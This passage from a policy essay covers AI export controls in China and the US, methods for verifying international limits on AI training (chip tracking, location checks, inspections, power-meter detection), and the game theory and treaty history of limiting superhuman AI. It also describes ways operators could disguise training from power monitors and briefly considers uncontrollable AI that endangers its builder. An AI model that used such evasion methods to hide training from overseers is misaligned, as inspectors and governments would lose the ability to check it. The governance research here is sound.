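- Its abilities are at a "global leading" level, which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Core technology includes weights, source code, the model's design and methods for making training more efficient. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter limit, although none reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. Many Chinese developers are short of chips, so they build models that use only a small part of their weights at a time. Such a model can have many parameters without needing as much computing to train. A developer could avoid the parameter test by making its model slightly smaller, but the third test might still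 apply. It covers rankings by overall performance, safety, training efficiency and even the number of user requests. Evaluators often disagree, so a company might not know whether its model qualifies.

Some exports would be banned outright. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists, among others, models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and AI for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure.

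One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, even if they had already started the deal by that date. The rule on transfers of control would cover a case like that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. Chinese authorities had that deal reversed through a security review. Registration gives officials information but is separate from the proposed licences.

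The draft is less strict about ordinary use than the American letter was. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, explains that the commerce ministry plans to exclude some model services, so a Chinese company might sell foreigners access to a model without exporting it. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The ministry has also proposed automatic licences for open-source releases and joint research, although the final rules may differ. If officials granted these licences freely, the draft would do little to stop companies publishing the weights of their best models.

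Companies began to change their products before the consultation ended. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The timing suggests that the draft had some influence, although Chinese officials had given other warnings about AI risks and Alibaba may have had commercial reasons to keep its best model closed. A company can also remove an ability from the version it releases and keep the original for its own use, much as Nvidia sold slower chips to China while still making faster ones for other customers.

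### Rented computers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could often rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as American controls on China tightened. A rule from October 2023 prohibited exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this included chips kept by a data centre that sold computing time to a Chinese customer.

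The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this. It applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give such a customer access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 counts for 15,840 units, so the limit is about 757 H100s. Under this rule, a Malaysian data centre could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, but it would need one to rent out 800.

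Under the rule, a data centre that bought its chips lawfully still needs a licence if it later starts renting too much computing to a restricted customer, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to obtain one. The rule counts data centres together if they share computing or workloads, which makes it harder to split a training run among several sites. It exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts, because officials consider them less dangerous. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements.

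The limit of 12 million units allows substantial training. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit, so 750 would take about two weeks. In ten months, the 750 chips could match the largest known Chinese runs. The rule would therefore make it harder for a Chinese company to catch up by renting an enormous cluster, but the company could still train models like those Chinese laboratories already produce.

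It is too early to measure the rule's effects, and its legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed that authority. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along.

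### A limit for rivals only

The stated purpose of the remote-access rule is to restrict the training of advanced models, so American policy already includes the idea of limiting AI development. But the restriction depends on the company's nationality. An American developer can rent the same data centre in Malaysia and train a model with 10²⁷ operations, even if that model is far more dangerous than anything a Chinese competitor could build with the same chips.

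The other measures do not restrict domestic training either. A Chinese company could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP under Announcement No. 48 and use it in China. Leaving domestic training unrestricted makes sense if the main danger is a foreign rival with powerful AI, but it does not address the argument that superhuman AI should be limited because it would be dangerous whoever built it.

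Alvin Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser of Four Corners Analysis argue in Lawfare that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls and would do better to regulate it at home. The Council on Foreign Relations complains that officials stretched export law in the Fable episode because Congress had not given them a law on AI. Both criticisms are fair, but the episode also showed that a government can get a frontier model switched off within hours. American officials lacked a legal power designed for that purpose and a published standard for using it.

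Export controls would remain an awkward substitute even with clearer standards, for two reasons given by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Companies transfer models electronically, so customs officers don't see them cross the border, and many models have so many uses that it is unclear whether they are "required" for any controlled item. SIPRI suggests listing specific sensitive applications, such as facial recognition. That could help with known military uses, but it would not cover a general-purpose model whose dangerous abilities nobody had anticipated.

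### When restricting access makes things less safe

Some critics think access controls can increase the danger they are supposed to reduce. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that people who lose access to a supervised service turn instead to smuggled chips, providers in other countries or open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody monitors what they do. The Fable case fits this description in one respect. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to bypass the safeguards, but it could watch for attacks only while people were using its service. A hacker who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and work in private.

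The controls also take tools away from defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to both models without warning, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered as a result. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the ban encouraged European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others GPS, so China and even Europe, an ally, each spent heavily on their own systems.

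This argument is strongest when the alternative is nearly as good as the model people have lost access to. Kimi K3 performed much worse than the best closed models on the government tests, so an attacker who had to switch to it would probably have been less dangerous, even without supervision. That gap may close, which would weaken the case for restricting access. Gomes does not oppose all restrictions, but argues that they work better when governments also offer a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services.

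By that standard, the remote-access rule is risky because it could push Chinese companies towards smuggled chips. The operator of a Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company at least knows who its customer is and how much computing it uses, and American officials can threaten the operator's supply of new chips if it does not cooperate. If the company used smuggled chips in China instead, the rule would still raise its costs, but officials would lose that influence and know less about what it was training.

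This objection would apply less to a limit on development in one way, because nobody can switch to an unsupervised copy of a model that no one has trained. Developers might instead move their training to secret sites. Whether that would make the world less safe depends on how large a secret project could become before someone found it.

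## Could forbidden AI development be detected?

A government that agreed to limit AI development would want to know whether its rivals were doing the same. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspectors, so it could not be used to check. A development limit would need its own means of verification, starting with the chips used for AI.

The number of chips determines how long a violator would have to stay hidden. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside a declared facility, would then perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 2 × 10²³ a year. They would take about 5 years to reach 10²⁴ operations, where the draft's ban begins, and about 50 years to reach 10²⁵. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about a month. The draft estimates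 that sixteen chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴, because it assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, a cluster small enough to escape registration would need years to reach the ban's threshold.

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to trace because so few companies can make them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow each one through testing, packaging and sale until somebody installs it at a declared site. A gap between the factory's output and the register would show that chips had gone missing.

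No government monitors chip production this way yet, but there are precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile plants for 13 years, weighing the larger vehicles that left and sometimes X-raying them. Monitoring chip production would miss chips stolen in transit, and those made in China's own factories if China stayed outside the agreement. If tracking failed altogether, governments could halt production, since only a handful of plants would have to close.

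Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, a plausible figure given the smuggling estimates. If those were H100s, one percent of them, or 10,000 chips, could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI had located the facilities housing only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

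A chip's response time can help to show where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That is precise enough for export controls, which have to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Beijing, but much too coarse to distinguish a declared data centre from a warehouse across town.

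This technology is partly in use. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's tracking tool covers more than 100,000 processors and that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check. An industry association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

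Location checks work best on chips whose owners cooperate. Scher and colleagues note that older chips would need a software update, which owners could decline to install, and that a determined government could probably defeat the security of current chips. Some governments may also distrust the checks. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, and that Nvidia denies they could.

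### Inspecting the sites and checking the work

The most mature verification method is visiting the clusters that governments have registered. Racks, cabling and cooling equipment make a data centre unmistakable from inside, and inspectors can compare the chips with the register. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

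The MIRI draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country for suspicious sites that nobody has registered. The host government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But the council that runs the regime must approve each inspection, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but would not reveal what was in the building.

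Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are computing, because a data centre that lawfully runs existing models for customers could use the same chips to train a forbidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how inspectors could check. The operator declares each job, including its code and data, through technology designed to keep the code and data secret from the inspectors. The inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match the declared ones. They also compare the amount of computing that all the declared jobs would need with an independent estimate of how much the chips have done, since a large gap suggests hidden work.

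The estimate could come from security features in the chips, from devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or from external sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified. But they say that engineers have yet to build many of these tools or test them under attack, and that operators could probably evade the technical checks until research progresses.

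Research on power meters has since advanced. During training, chips typically calculate, exchange results and update the model's weights in a repeating cycle, so their electricity use follows a regular pattern. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the power use of a single Nvidia H200 in five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

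In practice, an inspector would prefer to put one power meter on the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but monitoring over a whole day still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small trials, training an equally good model with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing.

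These results are encouraging, because a simple meter is cheap and reveals no trade secrets. They also partly answer the concern in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) that operators might fool such classifiers at little cost. But one study used a single chip and the other used simulated data centres. False alarms could also be a problem. With a 1% false-alarm rate on every five-minute reading, each honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, so 1,000 honest sites would together set off about one a day, which a team of inspectors could investigate.

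Governments could instead make the chips unsuitable for training. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent large training runs while leaving customers' services available. Scher and Thiergart think this would be harder to defeat than a system that recognises training from simple chip measurements, though they also see many drawbacks. As a last resort, the operator could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. That check is simple and reliable, but the owner loses all use of the chips.

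### Finding a site that nobody declared

A secret cluster gives off heat and uses electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how visible these signs are for clusters of different sizes. The training times below use the same assumptions as the 16-chip example.

| H100s | Power needed | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a chiller plant far too large for the building | 3 days |
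| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 9 to 10 months |

Analysts can find most sites of 10,000 H100 chips in satellite images, without the host country's permission. In one test, a program searching such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This was a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

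Electricity records can help find data centres only if the utility cooperates. Unlike an office, a data centre uses power at a steady rate day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A steady load of 10 megawatts can therefore justify inspecting a site but doesn't prove it is a data centre. At 0.1 megawatts, millions of commercial customers have comparable loads.

Workers may reveal a secret site that satellites miss. A large site needs builders, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers as well as AI staff, and any of them might talk. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and would cancel contracts that forbid them to speak. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the most readily available kind of check, since they need no new technology. Nobody can say how often they would work, because that depends on how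 many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A site with 1,000 chips needs fewer workers than one with 100,000, so this method is also less effective for smaller sites.

There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the largest training runs could be detected. A project on the scale of today's frontier models needs thousands of chips for months, and several independent methods could reveal it. Enforcing the MIRI draft's limit would require detecting much smaller projects. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the limit in a month, and satellites do not reliably find clusters of that size. The draft relies on sales records, informants and inspections to find the clusters that satellites miss, but no one has tested whether they could.

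### Research leaves fewer traces

A better training algorithm may begin as a few pages of mathematics, and researchers can often test it on a small cluster, so satellites and power meters will not reveal the work. Scher and colleagues would monitor the researchers instead. Officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs and place auditors in certain organisations. Officials might notice that several leading specialists had stopped publishing and moved to the same unexplained employer, or that colleagues gave conflicting accounts of a project.

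How well this would work depends on who could make the forbidden discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could plausibly keep in touch with all of them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of the field. Following so many people would require surveillance that few democracies would accept.

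Governments have monitored scientists before. An international centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons researchers to do peaceful work, partly so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Those researchers had worked in secret weapons programmes, whereas much AI expertise is in universities and private companies. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

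Licensing training runs offers an indirect check on forbidden research, because inspectors who review a developer's code could recognise an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. This would catch a company that used forbidden research in a declared run, but not one that saved its discovery for a secret run or sold it abroad. The case that forbidden research could be detected is therefore much weaker than the case that large training runs could be, even though the compute limit depends on detecting both.

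### Why detection would become harder

Better algorithms would make small clusters more useful. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that the 16 H100s would need 50 years to train today would take them less than two years if they started three years from now. Baker and colleagues conclude that no regime is likely to indefinitely prevent a particular ability from spreading. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments had time to prepare defences before others caught up.

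A growing stock of chips makes violations harder to detect even if inspectors remain equally thorough. If they account for 99% of 20 million chips, 200,000 are missing. If the stock doubles, the same success rate leaves 400,000 missing, but a violator needs no more chips than before.

Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. If this becomes practical for frontier models, a rule that exempts small clusters will be less effective, because developers could combine several exempt clusters for one forbidden training run. Each site would use less power and give off less heat than a single large data centre, but the project would still need the same total number of chips and more places to keep them.

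Models can also gain abilities after their main training, through fine-tuning or by computing for longer on each problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and use may stop being a reliable boundary. A power meter might correctly show that a data centre is only running an existing model, while that model solves problems its developers never expected it to. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use models, which is more intrusive, and researchers have not yet worked out a full system for doing this.

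### "The Closing Window"

These trends are the subject of an August 2026 paper from MIRI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that do not want to restrict AI today would still be able to do so later. He identifies 15 ways in which they could lose that ability and judges how hard each would be to reverse. They affect six capacities:

| Capacity | What erodes it | Could governments recover it? | What would help preserve it |
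|---|---|---|---|
| Locating existing chips | Smuggling, sales to many small buyers, secret stockpiles | With difficulty | Searching for stockpiles, building location checks into new chips, renting out computing instead of selling chips to small buyers |
| Tracking new chips | Chipmaking spreading to more companies and countries | With difficulty | Restricting exports of chipmaking equipment |
| Checking what chips do | New ways to defeat monitoring | Yes | Funding monitoring tools that can withstand attacks by states |
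| Limiting dangerous training | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI, training across many sites | Almost impossible once better algorithms or new kinds of AI exist | Restricting research, once a limit is in force |
| Containing a dangerous model | Someone training, stealing or releasing one | Almost impossible | Tracking AI abilities, so that governments can act before such a model exists |
| Reaching an agreement | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, distrust, war | Depends on the cause | Talks and exchanges of information between the United States and China |

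Barnett gives a numerical rate for only one of these causes, the fall in the compute needed for a given ability. Estimates of this fall range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year, which is too wide to predict when any of these capacities would fail. For chips, he says only that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. The supply chain may stay concentrated for a long time, since new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. So the paper gives good reasons to expect several of these capacities to weaken, but little evidence of how soon.

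He argues for acting early because nobody would recognise the point of no return. A frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, it may be unable to prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Governments would then have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. This is a strong reason to detect training before it finishes, however fast algorithms improve.

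Barnett recommends five measures for now: tracking existing chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring tools, tracking AI abilities and starting diplomacy. He describes their cost as relatively small, though universities and small companies that could no longer buy their own chips might disagree. Most of the measures would also help to enforce export controls. None would slow research on algorithms, which is one of the sources of erosion he considers almost impossible to reverse and the only one for which he gives a rate. Even if governments followed all his advice and kept track of the chips, dangerous training could reach a point where it no longer needed many of them.

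### What uranium inspectors can do

People who propose AI inspections often cite the nuclear inspection system, and Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one the IAEA uses. The comparison holds in several respects. Enriching uranium and training a large model both require specialised equipment that few companies make. Both also have lawful uses, so inspectors must distinguish forbidden from permitted work without closing every facility. Belfield's count of suppliers suggests that AI chips may be even easier to control at the source.

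Nuclear inspectors also have trouble with secret sites. They failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, although they regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared material. An AI inspectorate limited to registered data centres would probably repeat that failure.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium when it enters and leaves a plant, so a missing kilogram shows up in the accounts. They can also find traces of enrichment on equipment long after the work has stopped. An AI chip keeps no comparable trace of past calculations, so inspectors have to record its activity at the time. Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing.

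The requirements for a nuclear weapon are also fairly stable. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, and that gap does not shrink every year. Even a better bomb design requires kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for. Better algorithms, however, reduce the number of chips needed to develop AI, and developers may eventually need so few that inspectors cannot find them.

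## Would governments agree to limit development, and should they?

Vernor Vinge expected that if governments banned superhuman AI, somebody else would build it first. Whether he was right depends on what each government expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, is a simple way to examine this.

Suppose two states can each hold back from building superhuman AI or race to build it. The table shows how much one state values each outcome. The other state sees its own situation the same way.

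| This state's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth 4 if the winner can control what it builds and use it to dominate its rival. Racing is then always the better choice, since a state gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge assumes it in his objection.

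But superhuman AI might endanger its builder as well as everyone else, so racing alone is worth only 2. A state should still race if it is sure its rival will race, but it should hold back if it is sure its rival will hold back. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 50%, and above that holding back is better. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could catch a hare alone. The required probability rises with the value of racing alone. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a state would need to be about 67% sure that its rival would hold back.

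The dispute over a ban is largely about which of these games governments are playing. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, thinks people assume a prisoner's dilemma too quickly. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superhuman AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If a world your country leads is worth 1 to you, racing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value you place on a world with shared leadership. Mutual restraint is therefore better unless you value a shared world at less than about 56% of one your country leads.

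If a leader instead put the risk of racing at 2%, and thought restraint would remove it entirely, racing alone would be worth 0.98. This leader would race unless a shared world was worth almost as much as a dominated one. Two leaders with the same ambitions can therefore have different incentives because they disagree about the danger. Carlsmith says that a leader who saw no danger might race whatever others did and might not want everyone to slow down. President Trump's promise not to rein AI in suggests that he is closer to this position, though a speech is weak evidence of what his government would accept in a negotiation.

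Verification would help in both games. In the stag hunt it raises *p*, because a rival that expects inspectors to catch it is more likely to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma it lowers the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose the other side discovers a secret project with probability *d*, early enough to start racing too, which leaves both with 1. The expected payoff from cheating is then 4 − 3*d*, which is less than 3 once *d* exceeds one third. So catching half of all secret projects in time would be enough to deter cheating in this example. Inspectors are more likely to catch a project in time if it uses 100,000 chips than if it uses 1,000.

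### What earlier treaties suggest

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined Wassenaar and four other arrangements that governments have used to control dangerous technologies. Those four were meant to limit weapons themselves, and each had at least one serious failure.

| Agreement | Purpose | How parties check | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections by the IAEA | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Inspections, with reports to the UN Security Council | Iran ran a secret programme, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 |
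| START treaties | Reduce American and Russian nuclear arsenals | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Eliminate chemical weapons | Routine and challenge inspections | Syria used chemical weapons and did not fully comply with inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Eliminate biological weapons | Mostly the states' own reports | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme until defectors exposed it |

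Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and contrast the inspections for nuclear and chemical weapons with the lack of them for biological weapons. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because inspectors did not discover Iran's secret nuclear programme. Political opponents revealed it, much as defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. But inspectors could then go to Iran and confirm that it had broken its obligations, and their findings led to sanctions and eventually to an agreement in 2015. Inspections may therefore be most useful for confirming accusations so that other governments are willing to act on them. This supports the MIRI draft's combination of protected whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

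The 2015 agreement also shows that a deal can collapse even when inspectors confirm compliance. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, partly because the Trump administration thought the limits too weak, although inspectors reported that Iran was complying. As the sanctions tightened, Iran began to break the limits. An agreement on AI would face the same risk whenever one of its leading members elected a new government.

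Monitoring can also reveal information that a country wants to protect. The United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its companies' secrets. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a rival is complying may also learn its weaknesses.

For AI, this problem is worst where an agreement allows some development to continue. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that builds no AI of its own, and the regulator can approve the next model without telling competitors how it works. Carlsmith doubts that an international body could do the same. If it employed both American and Chinese experts, each government would expect its best methods to reach the other, which might use them in a secret project. The MIRI draft would face this difficulty every time a developer applied for a licence, because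 it puts American and Chinese inspectors in the same facility. A plain ban avoids the difficulty because nobody submits any plans, so licensing may be easier than a ban within one country but harder between rivals. But a plain ban has no procedure for allowing work that has become safe, and Carlsmith thinks governments would be less likely to adopt a ban than a licensing system.

Treaties can also reward members. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates help countries use the technology peacefully, and the nuclear agency reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear industries. An AI agreement could offer members safe medical or scientific systems. This would probably attract countries that cannot build such systems themselves, but it would matter less to the United States or China, which can build their own.

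In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre set out general conditions for successful arms control. States must want the limit, which depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. The limit must also be feasible, which means the rule is clear, states can comply and check on each other, and few countries have to agree. Most of the world condemns chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach because they are so much more useful to the states that have them. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works best for weapons "that are not especially valuable".

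By that standard, superhuman AI is a very poor candidate for limits if its builder can control it, since it would be useful for almost everything a military does. If nobody can control it, it has little military value. Whether governments would agree to limits therefore depends again on how dangerous they think it would be to its owner. The nuclear powers have never had quite this reason to give up their weapons, because a nuclear weapon in storage does not act on its own.

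The other conditions are more encouraging. Only two countries lead in frontier models, although more would have to join later. A limit on training compute is fairly clear, and a developer is unlikely to exceed it by accident. Accidents can destroy restraint, as happened in the Second World War. Britain and Germany initially avoided bombing each other's cities, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A limit on abilities would be easier to exceed by accident, because a company could measure them only after training, and a breach might cause a similar crisis.

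Countries at war have also complied better with simple, complete bans than with rules that have exceptions. Before the First World War, European governments banned poison gas, but only when it was released from projectiles. Germany used canisters for its first large chlorine attack, which the rule technically allowed. A limit that counts the operations used to train a model, but not those used to run it, could have a similar gap.

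Lamberth and Scharre also found that a ban may be easier before armed forces depend on a weapon. States have agreed in advance not to use blinding lasers or place nuclear weapons on the seabed. Superhuman AI doesn't exist yet, so a ban on it could still have this advantage. But governments already use weaker frontier models for cyber defence, and they may become less willing to stop as those models improve.

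The legal form of an agreement seems to matter less than the fear that others will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states, which found that one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led the other to violate them too. Its author, James Morrow, concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". This is a poor precedent for a country that limits its own AI development in the hope that others will follow.

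### Has a great power ever given up something this useful?

Sceptics often claim that no major power has given up a powerful military technology without having a substitute. Biological weapons do not refute this claim, because the United States had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological ones in 1969. The same is true of chemical weapons. When Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to scrap their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, both kept other missiles that could reach the same targets from submarines, aircraft or more distant launch sites.

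A better counterexample is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union largely gave up defending themselves against each other's missiles. A working defence would have been extremely valuable, and nothing else could have stopped an incoming missile. Both sides accepted the treaty because they feared that defences would cause a costly arms race and tempt one side to strike first. But the defences of the time were unreliable, and each side could still deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

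The claim is therefore mostly right, but it doesn't rule out a limit on superhuman AI, because governments could still use specialised systems instead for tasks such as finding software flaws or planning supplies. Aguirre hopes that such tools could provide much of what people want from more general AI. Carlsmith suspects that they would fall further short than Aguirre expects. If Carlsmith is right, governments would be giving up more than they did in any of these treaties.

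### Sanctions and sabotage

Inspectors cannot punish a government that breaks its promise. The nuclear agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, and each country then has to apply any sanctions through its own laws. This can work against a small state. But the United States, China and Russia are permanent members and can veto any measure, so the council could not punish the countries most likely to build superhuman AI.

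The members of an agreement could still act on their own by stopping sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to a violator. This would hurt most countries but have less effect on one with its own chip industry. Carlsmith describes agreements ranging from one that every country joins voluntarily to one that a single dominant power imposes on the rest. In 2024, Amodei proposed something between the two, a coalition of democracies that would use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a global system.

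The harshest form of enforcement is to attack the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating them through AI. They might start with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then bomb data centres if that failed. It calls the resulting stalemate "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In the two-state game, the threat of sabotage reduces the value of racing alone, so a state might hold back even without a treaty. States have already used cyberattacks and airstrikes against foreign nuclear programmes.

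The one serious advantage Carlsmith sees in this arrangement is that it could develop from existing rivalries without negotiation. But he finds it dangerously unstable, partly because it would fail once a country could defend its projects. It also requires good intelligence, since a state could otherwise miss some sites and attack others that are only serving customers. Without an agreed limit, no government could be sure which projects would provoke an attack. Both sides have nuclear weapons, so a mistake could cause a disaster of its own.

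A treaty could reduce the risk of such mistakes by defining the limit and keeping sabotage as a last resort. Carlsmith mentions an agreement to build approved data centres where the other side could easily destroy them. Each government would then have a reason to comply, since breaking the agreement could lose it those data centres. The loss could be serious, because the same buildings might also run the country's hospital and banking systems.

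### What would a limit cost?

An enforceable limit might still be a bad idea. Carlsmith supports building the ability to restrain AI development, but he thinks some ways of doing it could cause more harm than they prevent, mainly by concentrating power. A national regulator need not control any AI itself, just as aviation officials certify aircraft without building them. No neutral authority of this kind exists between countries, so governments might put all advanced development into a single joint project or let the strongest country enforce the rules. Whoever ran that project or enforced those rules could use the most powerful AI in the world for their own ends.

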